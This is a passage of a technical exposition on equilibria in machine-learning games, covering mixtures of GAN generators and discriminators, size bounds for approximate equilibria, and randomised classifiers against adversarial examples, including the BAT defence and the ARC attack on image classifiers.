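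Zhang measured how far the generator moves from the truth in a game with four weights. The generator started at the truth and minimised the payoff against the discriminator's best reply. The error in its covariance matrix rose from 0 to 2.11 on average with 10 samples, but rose to only 0.018 with 100,000. Zhang suspects that the errors stay small partly because gradient descent starts at the truth, and that other replies are equally good but have much larger errors.

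If the discriminator instead uses d adjustable complex-valued directions, it can measure the strength of every frequency in the signal. A generator that matches these strengths brings the payoff and both players' gradients to 0. The pair is consistent but not an equilibrium, because the discriminator can gain by turning its directions towards the remaining irregularities, although this gain shrinks as n grows.

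The third family filters the whole signal and measures the total energy of the result, which depends only on the strength of each frequency and so does not change when the signal shifts position. Once the generator matches the strengths in the sample, every discriminator in the family scores 0, so the generator forms a consistent equilibrium with any of them. With d filters and conditions that exclude degenerate cases, every point where both gradients vanish is such an equilibrium. In Zhang's simulations, the trained generator's average error fell from 0.97 with 10 samples to 0.009 with 100,000, slightly below the error of the sample covariance.

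The filters ignore exactly the irregularities that the generator cannot reproduce. They lose nothing important, because the strengths of the frequencies completely determine a Gaussian signal of this type, whereas the discriminators wx enforce only the mean. Zhang could choose the right features because the form of the distribution was known in advance, and describes extending the approach to non-Gaussian data as a challenge.

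## Getting an approximate equilibrium back with mixtures and wider networks

The games with the one-point generator and the narrow Gaussian generator have no equilibrium because some mixture of the generator's choices matches the data, but no single choice does. Letting the players mix their choices restores a value in most games between networks. A limited number of networks can then approximate the ideal mixture, and one larger network can approximate that combination. Each step reduces accuracy or increases size, and the amounts determine how much the final result guarantees.

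### What mixing restores

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many choices, and mixing can fail to produce an equilibrium when there are infinitely many. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, describe a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. If one player commits to a distribution first, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that in games that end in a win or a loss, minimax and maximin agree for mixed strategies unless the game contains arbitrarily large copies of the number game.

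Networks with bounded weights and a continuous payoff avoid this problem. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, relied instead on the fact that computers store weights with finite precision. A network of fixed size therefore has only finitely many settings, and von Neumann's theorem applies directly. The number of settings is enormous, up to 2^(32n) for a network with n 32-bit weights.

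A player can mix by drawing a network at random from a distribution over weights, in which case its payoff is the average of the individual networks' payoffs. It can also combine the models themselves, by averaging discriminators' outputs or mixing generated distributions. For a generator, the two methods are equivalent.

For discriminators, drawing one at random and averaging their outputs can give different payoffs. If two discriminators output 0.9 and 0.1 on the same real image, a random draw between them has an expected logarithmic payoff of (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.20, while their average output of 0.5 has a payoff of log 0.5 = −0.69. Averaging is never worse for the discriminator, because the logarithmic payoff is concave in its output. Under the Wasserstein payoff, which is linear, the two are equal.

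Arora and colleagues mix over weights, while Gidel and colleagues combine models. Combining models leaves fewer strategies to consider, since many distributions over weights produce the same combined model. Gidel and colleagues proved that the game has a value once players may use averages and mixtures, provided each player's models form a compact set and the payoff is convex-concave in the models. These combinations form a convex set whose closure is compact, as Sion's theorem requires.

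The restored value still depends on what the networks can represent. In the two-point game, suppose the generator outputs a single number g between −1/2 and 1/2, and the discriminator can be any 1-Lipschitz function. Every allowed g is at an average distance of 1 from the data, so the minimax value without mixing is 1. Mixing −1/2 and 1/2 equally lowers the payoff to 1/2, and no mixture does better, because the discriminator |x| gives a payoff of at least 1/2 against every allowed g. The game with mixing therefore has a value of 1/2, whereas an unrestricted generator would bring the payoff to 0.

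Gidel and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence. The best way to play the video game StarCraft II depends on whether a player can take 10 actions a second or 100. A developer who wants an agent to play well under human limits should therefore limit both the agent and its training opponent. Otherwise the opponent may win through precise tricks that no person could carry out.

### How many networks a mixture needs

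An optimal mixture may involve infinitely many networks, but a random sample from it is nearly as good. In a finite game where the opponent has M strategies and the payoff varies by at most D, we can draw T strategies independently from the optimal mixture and give each a probability of 1/T.

Against any one opposing strategy, the average payoff of the sample is an average of T independent numbers. The probability that it is worse than the optimal mixture's payoff by more than ε is at most e^(−2Tε²/D²). Adding up this probability over all M opposing strategies gives less than 1 as soon as

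T > D² log M / (2ε²).

Some sample of that size must then be within ε of optimal against every opposing strategy at once. With D = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 700 draws are enough against a million opposing strategies, and about 1,040 are enough against a billion. Althöfer published a version of this result in 1994, as did Lipton and Young.

The bound also applies to networks with 32-bit weights. For an opponent with n weights, log M is at most about 22n, so a sample of about 11nD²/ε² networks is enough. The usual proofs give a similar number without relying on finite precision. They use the covering argument from the analysis of finite data, with the grid laid over the opponent's weights.

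Arora and colleagues applied this argument to GANs. Their theorem assumes that some generator in the class can come arbitrarily close to always outputting x, for any point x. The payoff is the one from the covering argument, E_p[φ(D)] + E_q[φ(1 − D)], with the same bounds Δ and L_φ on the size and slope of φ. The discriminators have n weights, the networks' outputs change at a rate of at most L in the weights and L′ in the inputs, and C is a universal constant. Then a uniform mixture of

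T = C Δ² n log(L L′ L_φ n/ε) / ε²

generators forms an ε-approximate equilibrium with the discriminator that always outputs 1/2.

The value of this game is 2φ(1/2). A discriminator guarantees that payoff by always outputting 1/2. A generator can hold the discriminator to nearly the same payoff by drawing a data point x at random and outputting something very close to x, because a discriminator that changes slowly with its input cannot tell the two apart. The sampling argument then replaces this infinite mixture with T generators.

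The theorem needs no assumption about the data, and Arora and colleagues offer it as a reason why generators so often win in practice, leaving the discriminator little better than guessing. But it shows only that an approximate equilibrium exists, not that its generator produces varied outputs. Each of the T generators may produce practically one point, in which case the equilibrium generator is a list of roughly n/ε² outputs. Arora and colleagues had already shown that a discriminator of this size cannot tell such a short list from the data.

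Gidel and colleagues dropped the assumption about single points and covered a wider range of games, including those in which the generator cannot win. If the payoff is linear in each player's model, the number of networks that a player must combine is at most

K = (4D²n/ε²) log(4LR√n/ε),

where n is the number of the opponent's weights, R bounds the size of the weights, L is the rate at which the payoff changes with the weights, and D is the most that a player can change the payoff by switching networks. The log factor differs slightly between the main text and the appendix, and this is the appendix's version.

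The bound is for the worst case, and particular games may need far fewer networks. The two-point game, for example, needs only two one-point generators. Gidel and colleagues remark that a discriminator needs no mixing if its class contains a constant function. This is true when mixtures of generators can match the data well enough that no discriminator in the class can distinguish the two. With g limited to the range from −1/2 to 1/2, however, a constant discriminator guarantees only 0, although the value of the game is 1/2.

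### Whether the sampling bound can improve

For general games, the sampling bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, studied games whose payoffs are random zeros and ones. With high probability, every nearly optimal mixture in such a game uses at least a constant times (log M)/ε² strategies, as long as that number is small compared with the size of the game.

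Coordination between the players would not help either. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of strategies and tells each player only its own, and neither player can gain by departing from any recommendation. If each player independently mixes log M/ε² strategies, there are (log M)²/ε⁴ possible pairs. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that, in the worst case, a mediator cannot manage with far fewer pairs, even in zero-sum games, except when ε is very small relative to M.

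Any improvement therefore has to use the structure of a particular game. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) does this for games that end in a win or a loss, using the VC dimension. A player's VC dimension is the largest number of the opponent's strategies against which the player's own strategies produce every possible pattern of wins and losses. If d is the larger of the two players' VC dimensions, each player needs to mix only a constant times d/ε² strategies to reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, however many strategies the game has.

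A game with a huge number of strategies can thus have an approximate equilibrium that mixes very few of them. For networks the gain is likely to be modest, because the VC dimension of a network class usually grows with the number of weights. The bound would no longer depend on how fine the grid is, but would still depend on network size.

### Turning a mixture into one network

Practitioners train one generator and one discriminator, so the last step is to build a single network that behaves like a mixture or an average.

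Averages are the easier case. Two ReLU units can compute |x|/2, the average that one unit could not. To average any K networks, Gidel and colleagues feed them the same input side by side, multiply their last layers by 1/K, and add the outputs. The combined network computes the average exactly, for any activation function, and has Kn weights if each original network has n.

That count leaves out the connections between the K blocks, which are all zero. A dense network of the same width has weights for those connections too. With two or more hidden layers, most of its weights lie between hidden layers, so the total is closer to K²n.

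Mixtures of distributions are harder, because a generator has to switch between its parts at random. The two-point game shows how one network can do this. Let the random input z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the generator be

g(z) = −1 + max(0, s(z − 1/2) + 1) − max(0, s(z − 1/2) − 1).

This network has two ReLU units. Its output is −1 until z reaches 1/2 − 1/s, then rises with slope s, and is +1 from z = 1/2 + 1/s onwards. All but a fraction 2/s of the inputs therefore produce −1 or +1, equally often.

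Against a ramp generator of slope s, the best discriminator with values between −1 and 1 outputs 1 at the two data points and −1 everywhere between them, and it scores 4/s. This is 0.04 for s = 100, compared with 1 against a generator that always outputs +1. The ramp with s = 100 and a constant discriminator therefore form a 0.04-approximate pure equilibrium. A steeper ramp reduces the error, but no finite slope removes it, because a continuous function cannot jump from −1 to +1.

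Gidel and colleagues extended this idea to K generators that each turn one uniform random number into a sample. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal parts and compress each generator's input range into its own part, with steep ramps at the boundaries. The combined ReLU network has K(n + 6) weights. The compression multiplies some weights by K, so if the original weights are at most R, the new ones may be as large as KR. The new distribution differs from the exact mixture by at most 1/R in total variation, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event.

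The construction by Arora and colleagues, which they call a multi-way selector, uses a separate random number to make the choice:

1. The network receives an extra Gaussian input, in addition to the usual noise, and divides its range into T equally likely intervals.
2. For each interval, a small network with two layers computes a switch that is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, apart from narrow transitions at the ends.
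3. All T generators process the usual noise. Wherever a generator's switch is 0, the network subtracts a very large number just before that generator's final ReLU step, which forces its output to 0.
4. A final layer adds up the T outputs. Except in the transitions, only one of them can be nonzero.

The combined generator has one more layer than the originals and about Tn weights. Since T is proportional to n, the total grows like n²/ε², apart from constants and a logarithm. With a million weights per network and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^14 weights. Arora and colleagues left improving on this quadratic growth to future work, and in 2026 Zhao still explains restricted GAN equilibria with a small mixture and a selector.

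The result is an approximate pure equilibrium, but the combined generator has on the order of n² weights, and the proof shows only that discriminators with n weights cannot beat it by more than ε. The proof needs no size limit on alternative generators, because a constant discriminator gives every generator the same payoff.

### The theorem for a single pair of networks

Gidel and colleagues combined the three steps into a theorem that treats both players alike. Each player has a network with N weights, all between −R and R. D and L have the same meaning as before. The payoff must be linear in each player's model, and for some constant A, a change of t in total variation may change the payoff by at most At. Generators must be ReLU networks with a single uniform random input. The smaller generators they face must have outputs between 0 and 1 and be constant for inputs outside [0, 1].

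Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a pair of networks (w*, θ*) with N weights each such that

min φ(w*, θ) + ε + 2A/R ≥ max φ(w, θ*),

where the minimum and the maximum run only over smaller networks, with n weights each. The proof in the appendix allows

n = (ε/2D) √(N / log(4LR√N/ε)) − 6,

rounded down to a whole number, and requires the smaller networks' weights to be no larger than Rn/N.

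The term 2A/R applies when both players choose distributions. It falls to A/R when one player chooses a function, as in a Wasserstein GAN. When both choose functions, the term and the subtraction of 6 both disappear, and the smaller networks' weights may be as large as R. The proof lets each player lose up to ε relative to the value, so as written it bounds the difference between the two sides by 2ε. Halving ε brings the bound down to ε, but roughly halves n.

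The formula for n comes from counting weights. Imitating K small networks takes K(n + 6) weights, and K is proportional to n/ε², so N has to grow roughly like n²/ε². The main text gives n as Cε√(N/log(R√N/ε)) for a constant C, which the appendix identifies as 1/(2D).

In practice, n is very small. For networks with 100 million weights, R = 100 and ε = 0.01, the main text's formula gives n ≈ 23C. If the payoff varies by at most 1, then C = 1/2 and n ≈ 11.5, and subtracting 6 leaves smaller networks with about 5 weights each. The size limit then restricts each weight to at most 0.000005. The table gives n for other cases, with D = L = 1 and R = 100.

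| Weights in each trained network | Weights in the smaller networks, ε = 0.1 | Weights in the smaller networks, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 113 | 5 |
| 10 billion | about 1,100 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | about 10,600 | about 1,000 |

L = 1 is optimistic for a deep network, but L appears only inside the logarithm. The limit on the size of the weights is more restrictive. It is about 0.0001 even in the most favourable case in the table, and a small network whose weights are all that close to zero hardly responds to its input. The theorem therefore establishes that such equilibria exist and how they scale, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the networks people train.

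### The conditions in the theorem

Requiring a linear payoff rules out the original GAN but allows the Wasserstein payoff and the self-play payoff, which is the probability that one policy beats another. The proof needs linearity because the sampling argument estimates the average payoff of the sampled networks, while the theorem needs the payoff of their average. These differ when the payoff contains a logarithm, as in the earlier example, where they were −1.20 and −0.69. Gidel and colleagues point out that a grid over all averages and mixtures could replace linearity in one part of the proof, but its size would be hard to bound. Arora and colleagues can allow a concave payoff because their discriminator is constant and needs no averaging.

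The single random input is also unusual. A ReLU generator with one input can produce only points along a curve made of straight pieces, while image generators typically use a hundred or more random inputs. Gidel and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to more inputs but expect the proof to be very challenging, and they suggest deeper networks as one possibility. The selector of Arora and colleagues already works this way for generators with any number of inputs, but it needs an additional input and a less standard architecture.

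The difference in size between the players matters most for what the equilibrium means. In an ordinary equilibrium, neither player gains by switching to another network of its own size, but the guarantee here covers only much smaller opponents. Suppose a combined generator produces a list of T points, while the data are spread out in many dimensions. Small discriminators may be unable to distinguish the generated points from the data. But a ReLU network can surround each of the T points with a narrow dip, using a number of weights per point proportional to the dimension. The generator needs about as many weights to store the points. A discriminator of roughly the generator's size could therefore recognise nearly every generated sample, and the pair would be far from an equilibrium between players of equal size.

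Making the generator even larger does not remove the problem, because the discriminator could grow with it. Gidel and colleagues conclude that networks with far more weights than their opponents can reach a meaningful approximate equilibrium. That is a sensible reading of the theorem, but the theorem gives less reason for confidence in a GAN whose discriminator is about as large as its generator.

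### Equilibria for players with limited search

Oliehoek and colleagues instead limited the players' means of finding a better reply, and let them use mixtures of any networks of a given architecture. A player's resource-bounded best reply is the best strategy its search procedure can find, for example by gradient training from a few random starting points. A pair of mixtures is a resource-bounded equilibrium if each player runs its search once against the other's mixture and finds nothing that improves its payoff.

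The strength of a resource-bounded equilibrium depends on how well the players can search for better replies. If both can always find a reply within ε of the best, it is also an ε-approximate equilibrium. If their searches never find a better reply, every pair of strategies qualifies. Unlike the theorems about network size, the definition accounts for the possibility that an opponent can represent a winning reply but cannot find it.

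A player with a single network can get stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change of weights helps but a distant setting would. Mixing also removes this failure, because a player with a mixture can always improve by moving a little probability to that distant setting. In a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is therefore a full equilibrium. Finding the better network is still difficult.

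Oliehoek and colleagues tested mixtures on data from 9 or 16 Gaussian clusters in the plane. Their algorithm keeps all the networks found so far, solves the small game between them, and adds new networks trained to respond to that solution. With nine randomly placed clusters, the mixture covered all of them using 1,463 weights in total, while an ordinary GAN with 7,653 weights missed some. Around the data, the mixed discriminator's output was close to 1/2, as in the theoretical solution.

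They also trained new networks to attack each finished solution, and scored the solution by adding the attacking generator's gain to the attacking discriminator's gain. The mixture lost almost nothing even to large attackers, while the ordinary GAN lost to small ones, and training larger GANs did not reliably help. A third method, MGAN, which trains several generators against shared discriminating networks, was in between.

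The attackers come from a search that may miss the best reply, so the measured gains are only a lower bound on what an opponent could achieve. The data were also very simple. Oliehoek and colleagues chose them because anyone can see whether a generator has missed a cluster in the plane, whereas measures of variety in images are crude.

### Mixtures of image generators

Arora and colleagues tried small mixtures on images with a method they call MIX+GAN. It trains up to five generators and five discriminators of the same architecture, each with its own weights, and pits every generator against every discriminator. It also learns the probability of using each network. Training tended to reduce some of these probabilities almost to zero, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from equal probabilities.

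They measured the results on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score, for which higher is better:

| Model | Inception score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN with five times as many weights | 7.34 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
| Mixture of five Wasserstein GANs | 4.04 |
| Real images | 11.24 |

The most informative comparison is with the larger DCGAN, which has about as many weights as the mixture. Arora and colleagues tuned it over 27 combinations of settings, but it gained only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the mixture, so the extra weights alone do not explain the improvement. Dividing the weights among separate networks seems to have made them easier to train, or better suited to varied images.

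These results don't test the theorem. Five generators are far fewer than the millions the bound calls for, and the Inception score does not measure whether either player could gain by changing strategy. Other GANs of the time scored higher without mixing, up to 8.59. When Arora and colleagues tried adding mixtures to the best of these models, its score fell.

### Colonel Blotto with one pair of networks

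Gidel and colleagues tested a single pair of networks on a game where the best way to play is random. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their armies among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of battlefields, so it soon becomes impossible to list a probability for each division. A generator network avoids the list by turning random noise into a division of the army, so a single network is already a mixed strategy for the original game.

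The experiment used three battlefields, equal armies that could be split into any fractions, and a smooth payoff instead of the number of battlefields won. Each player was a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 random inputs. Both networks trained simultaneously by gradient steps, in repeated runs with 40 random seeds.

To test a trained player, Gidel and colleagues drew 5,000 divisions from it and used gradient ascent to find the single division that did best against them. This test is stricter than the theorem's because the payoff is linear in the opponent's distribution, so the best single division does at least as well as any mixture, including one that a much larger network might produce. Gradient ascent could still miss the best division, which would make the player look safer than it was.

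The best reply's advantage and the gradients both shrank during training. By the end, the network had learned to avoid two extremes in dividing its army. One is splitting the army equally among the three battlefields, which loses two of them to an opponent that puts half its troops on each of those two. The other is concentrating the army on one battlefield, which loses the other two to an opponent that divides its troops between them.

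These networks take 16 random inputs, but the theorem covers only networks with one. The experiment suggests that this restriction comes from the method of proof and that a single pair of networks can come close to an equilibrium without it. However, the game has only three battlefields, so every division of the army is a point in a triangle, and a network of this size can cover a triangle much more easily than the space of images or of StarCraft strategies.

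## Classifiers against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Defending against such inputs is another zero-sum game, but here only one of the players is a network. A developer chooses a classifier h, and an adversary moves each input x to some point x′ within a distance ε of x. The payoff is the share of inputs that h then gets wrong, which the adversary tries to raise and the developer to lower. When the adversary moves second and plays its best reply, the payoff is the adversarial risk,

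R(h) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ],

where y is the correct label and 1{…} equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

### Who commits first

In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer commits to a classifier before the adversary chooses perturbations. At each step the developer searches for perturbations that fool the current network, then adjusts its weights to do better on the perturbed inputs. The goal is to minimise the adversarial risk, and the smallest achievable risk is the minimax value of the game.

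An adversary that moved first would have to perturb the data without seeing the classifier. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) relates this case to transferable attacks, which have to work against a wide range of classifiers. If the game has an order-of-play gap, an attack tailored to a known classifier can do more damage than any transferable attack can guarantee.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the adversary randomise, so that it can send the same input to several points within ε. This doesn't help the adversary if the classifier commits first, because the adversary can then pick the worst point for each input, but it can help if the adversary commits first. With randomisation, the perturbed data distributions form a convex and compact set, and the payoff is linear in them. The adversary's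 side of the game therefore meets the conditions of Sion's theorem, and any remaining duality gap comes from the limits on the classifier.

### One dataset, three values

Meunier and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. Half of the data are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive and lie at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The adversary can move each input by up to 1. The developer has two classifiers, "left" and "right". "Left" labels a point positive if it is below −1/2, and "right" labels a point positive if it is above 1/2.

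Each classifier gets a quarter of the data wrong without an attack and all of it wrong under attack. The adversary moves all the positive inputs to 0, and the negative ones to −1 against "left" or to +1 against "right".

Suppose the developer draws one of the two classifiers at random for each input, and the adversary cannot see the draw. Moving a negative input to either side then causes a misclassification only half the time. The adversary can still get every positive input misclassified by moving it to 0, which both classifiers label as negative. The risk is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4, down from 1 without mixing.

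If the adversary commits first and sends every negative input to +1, it achieves a risk of only 1/2, because the developer would choose "left". If it instead sends each negative input to −1 or +1 by a coin flip, both classifiers have a risk of 3/4. So when both players randomise, the game has an equilibrium with value 3/4. When the developer must commit to a single classifier, the minimax is 1 and the maximin is still 3/4.

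A classifier outside this pair, which labels every input negative, does better than the mixture. It gets only the positive inputs wrong, so its risk is 1/2 whatever the adversary does. No classifier can guarantee a lower risk, because the adversary can move all the data to 0, where positive and negative inputs are identical. The game with unrestricted classifiers therefore has a pure equilibrium with value 1/2.

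### Any decision rule

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that such an equilibrium always exists under these conditions:

- There are two labels, and the payoff is the error rate.
- The classifier may label any measurable region of d-dimensional space positive.
- The adversary can move each input by up to ε at no cost, and may split an input's probability among several points.

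If both labels are equally common, the value is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each positive input is matched with a negative one. If a pair is at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both inputs to their midpoint, where any rule must get one of them wrong. In the example above, every pair is within 2ε = 2, so D = 0 and the value is 1/2.

Decision regions are all-or-nothing and cannot be blended, so the usual minimax theorems do not apply. Pydi and Jog's proof uses a different property. Let v(A) be the probability that an input lies within ε of a region A. Then for any two regions,

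v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Suppose one classifier labels the set A positive and another labels the set B positive. The inequality implies that at least one of the classifiers for A ∪ B and A ∩ B has a risk no higher than the average of the original two. In the example, the classifier for the union has a risk of 1, but the intersection is empty, so its classifier labels everything negative. For more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that minimax equals maximin, but guarantee only an approximate equilibrium.

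### An adversary that pays to move

Pinot and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also consider two labels and a very large set of classifiers, the signs of all continuous functions, but prove that the game has no pure equilibrium.

They started from the kind of equilibrium that Pydi and Jog describe and regarded it as pathological. Suppose positive inputs are normally distributed with mean 1 and negative inputs with mean −1, both with variance 1, and ε = 0.5. The adversary shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other. The best boundary is still at 0, and the error rate rises from 16% to 31%. Neither player can improve, but the adversary moves every input, including those the classifier already gets wrong and those too far from the boundary to cross it.

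Pinot and colleagues therefore penalise the adversary for moving inputs. The payoff becomes the error rate minus λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, where λ is between 0 and 1. The adversary now moves only the inputs that it can push to the wrong side. With the first penalty, it moves all the positive inputs just above the boundary to the other side, leaving only negative inputs in that strip. The classifier then does better by labelling the strip negative, but the attack is no longer the best one against the changed classifier. The same happens for every classifier, so no pair of classifier and attack is stable. Pinot and colleagues also infer a positive order-of-play gap, which follows only if each player's best commitment exists.

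They then prove that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier h₁ in this game. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α, where h₂ is the best reply to the best attack on h₁, and α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

For example, let λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, and consider an input that h₁ labels correctly but that lies within ε of its boundary. Against h₁ alone, the adversary moves the input across the boundary and gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The classifier h₂ reverses the labels of h₁ in the strips on both sides of the boundary. Against the mixture, if the adversary leaves the input in place, only h₂ is wrong and the adversary gains 0.2. If it moves the input across, only h₁ is wrong and it gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The adversary could also fool h₂ by moving an input from just outside the strips into them, but it would gain 0.2 and incur a penalty of 0.3, so it leaves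 such inputs in place.

The mixture works here because the penalty on some attacks outweighs their gain. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and no value of α satisfies the theorem's condition. As Pydi and Jog point out, their result concerns the standard adversary, which faces no penalty, so the two theorems do not contradict each other.

### Drawing from a restricted class

Practical classifiers are networks of a fixed size, which make up only a small part of the set of all measurable rules. For restricted classes, Meunier and colleagues proved that minimax equals maximin if the developer may choose a classifier from the class at random and the adversary may also randomise. The loss must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, which holds for the error rate of networks with continuous activation functions if ties count as errors. The game has an exact equilibrium when the set of classifiers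 is finite, but for an infinite set the theorem guarantees only an approximate one unless the set is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the weights. The error rate generally does not meet this last condition.

They also show that a single classifier is enough to close the gap if the set of weights is convex and the loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression with bounded weights. However, Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. The result also doesn't apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

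Closing the gap does not by itself tell the developer how much a mixture lowers the risk. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, derived an exact formula. For each input, take the share of classifiers in the mixture that the adversary could fool individually, and subtract the largest share that it could fool with one perturbation. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. Then

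risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

In Meunier and colleagues' example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the negative inputs and 0 for the positive ones, so the average gap is 1/4 and the risk falls from 1 to 3/4. A mixture beats every classifier in the class exactly when its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk in the class.

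How much mixing helps depends heavily on how the classifiers' boundaries are arranged. Suppose the data consist of a single point in the plane, and each classifier has a straight boundary at distance ε from it, in a different direction. The adversary can fool any one of these classifiers, but each perturbation fools at most one, so a mixture over all directions has a risk of 0 although every member has a risk of 1. If the boundaries are nested at constant distances, a single perturbation fools all the vulnerable classifiers, so mixing has no benefit. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with four data points in the plane, where no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3 but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4.

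Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the best mixing probabilities for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the two adversarial risks, and let P be the probability of an input on which the adversary can fool either classifier but not both at once. If P is larger than |η₁ − η₂|, the best mixture uses each classifier with probability 1/2 and has risk (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. Otherwise it is best to use only the better classifier. Mixing two classifiers can never bring the risk below half that of the worse one, so pairing a robust network with a fragile one helps little.

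### Replacing the draw with a vote

With two labels, a deterministic rule can always do at least as well as a random mixture of rules. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved this by applying thresholds to the mixture's probabilities. If the mixture labels x positive with probability p(x), each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic rule that labels x positive when p(x) is above t.

For a negative input, the adversary looks for the reachable point where p is largest. If that largest value is 0.7, the adversary can fool every rule with a threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of the rules. The same reasoning applies to positive inputs. The mixture's risk is therefore at least the average risk of the threshold rules, and equals it for any finite mixture. At least one threshold rule has a risk no higher than this average. In the earlier example, rules with thresholds below 1/2 label both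 outer regions positive and have a risk of 1. Rules with higher thresholds label everything negative and have a risk of 1/2. The average is 3/4, which is also the mixture's risk.

Applying a threshold to a finite mixture of classifiers gives a weighted vote among them. If the positive regions of a class are closed under unions and intersections, every such vote already belongs to the class, and mixing cannot help. The class of all measurable classifiers has this closure property, but the class of linear classifiers does not, since the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. Similarly, a network of fixed size usually cannot compute the vote of several networks of that size.

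Whether randomising is useful depends on which resource is limited. A vote among five networks requires running all five on each input, while a random draw requires running only one. As with GANs, one larger model can replace the mixture. But the vote may be strictly better than the mixture it replaces, whereas a combined generator only imitates its mixture.

### Three or more labels

The threshold argument requires exactly two labels, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a counterexample by Trillos and colleagues with more than two. The problem can arise with three equally likely inputs, each with a different label, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. The adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three.

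A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three inputs, because it must assign that input's label everywhere within ε of it, including the areas that the others can also reach. The other two are then vulnerable, so the risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can achieve a risk of 1/2 by choosing between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two inputs could have ended up, and assigning the only possible label elsewhere. The adversary can guarantee at least this risk by sending each input to the midpoint of one of its two sides at random. The game therefore has a gap of 1/6 for deterministic classifiers, even though they may use any decision rule.

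In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study this problem for discrete data. They conclude that randomisation can be crucial to robustness when there are many labels.

| Classifier's choices | Adversary | Payoff | Does minimax equal maximin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measurable rule, two labels | Moves inputs by up to ε | Error rate | Yes, with a pure equilibrium (Pydi and Jog) |
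| Any measurable rule, three or more labels | Moves inputs by up to ε | Error rate | Not always |
| Sign of any continuous function | Moves inputs by up to ε and pays a penalty | Error rate minus penalty | No pure equilibrium (Pinot and colleagues) |
| One member of a restricted class | Moves inputs by up to ε | Error rate | Not always |
| One member of a convex class | Moves inputs by up to ε | Loss convex in the weights | Yes (Meunier and colleagues) |
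| Random draw from a restricted class | Moves inputs by up to ε and may randomise | Bounded loss, upper semicontinuous in the input | Yes (Meunier and colleagues) |

### How robust trained mixtures are

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, trains a second on adversarial examples against the first, and then picks between them at random with fixed probabilities. They tested this mixture on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. They attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. To adapt PGD to the mixture, they used the average loss of the two networks. The mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially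 trained network.

The improvement disappeared under a better attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that PGD on the average loss can miss perturbations that would fool one of the networks. Suppose an input lies 0.9ε from the boundary of each of two linear classifiers, in perpendicular directions. A step of length ε straight towards either boundary would fool that classifier. But the average loss rises fastest along the diagonal, where a step of the same length moves only 0.71ε towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

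Their attack, ARC, instead goes through the networks one at a time. For each, it proposes a change that would fool that network and keeps the change unless the mixture's average accuracy rises. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Network and dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Single network, PGD | BAT mixture, adapted PGD | BAT mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
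| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

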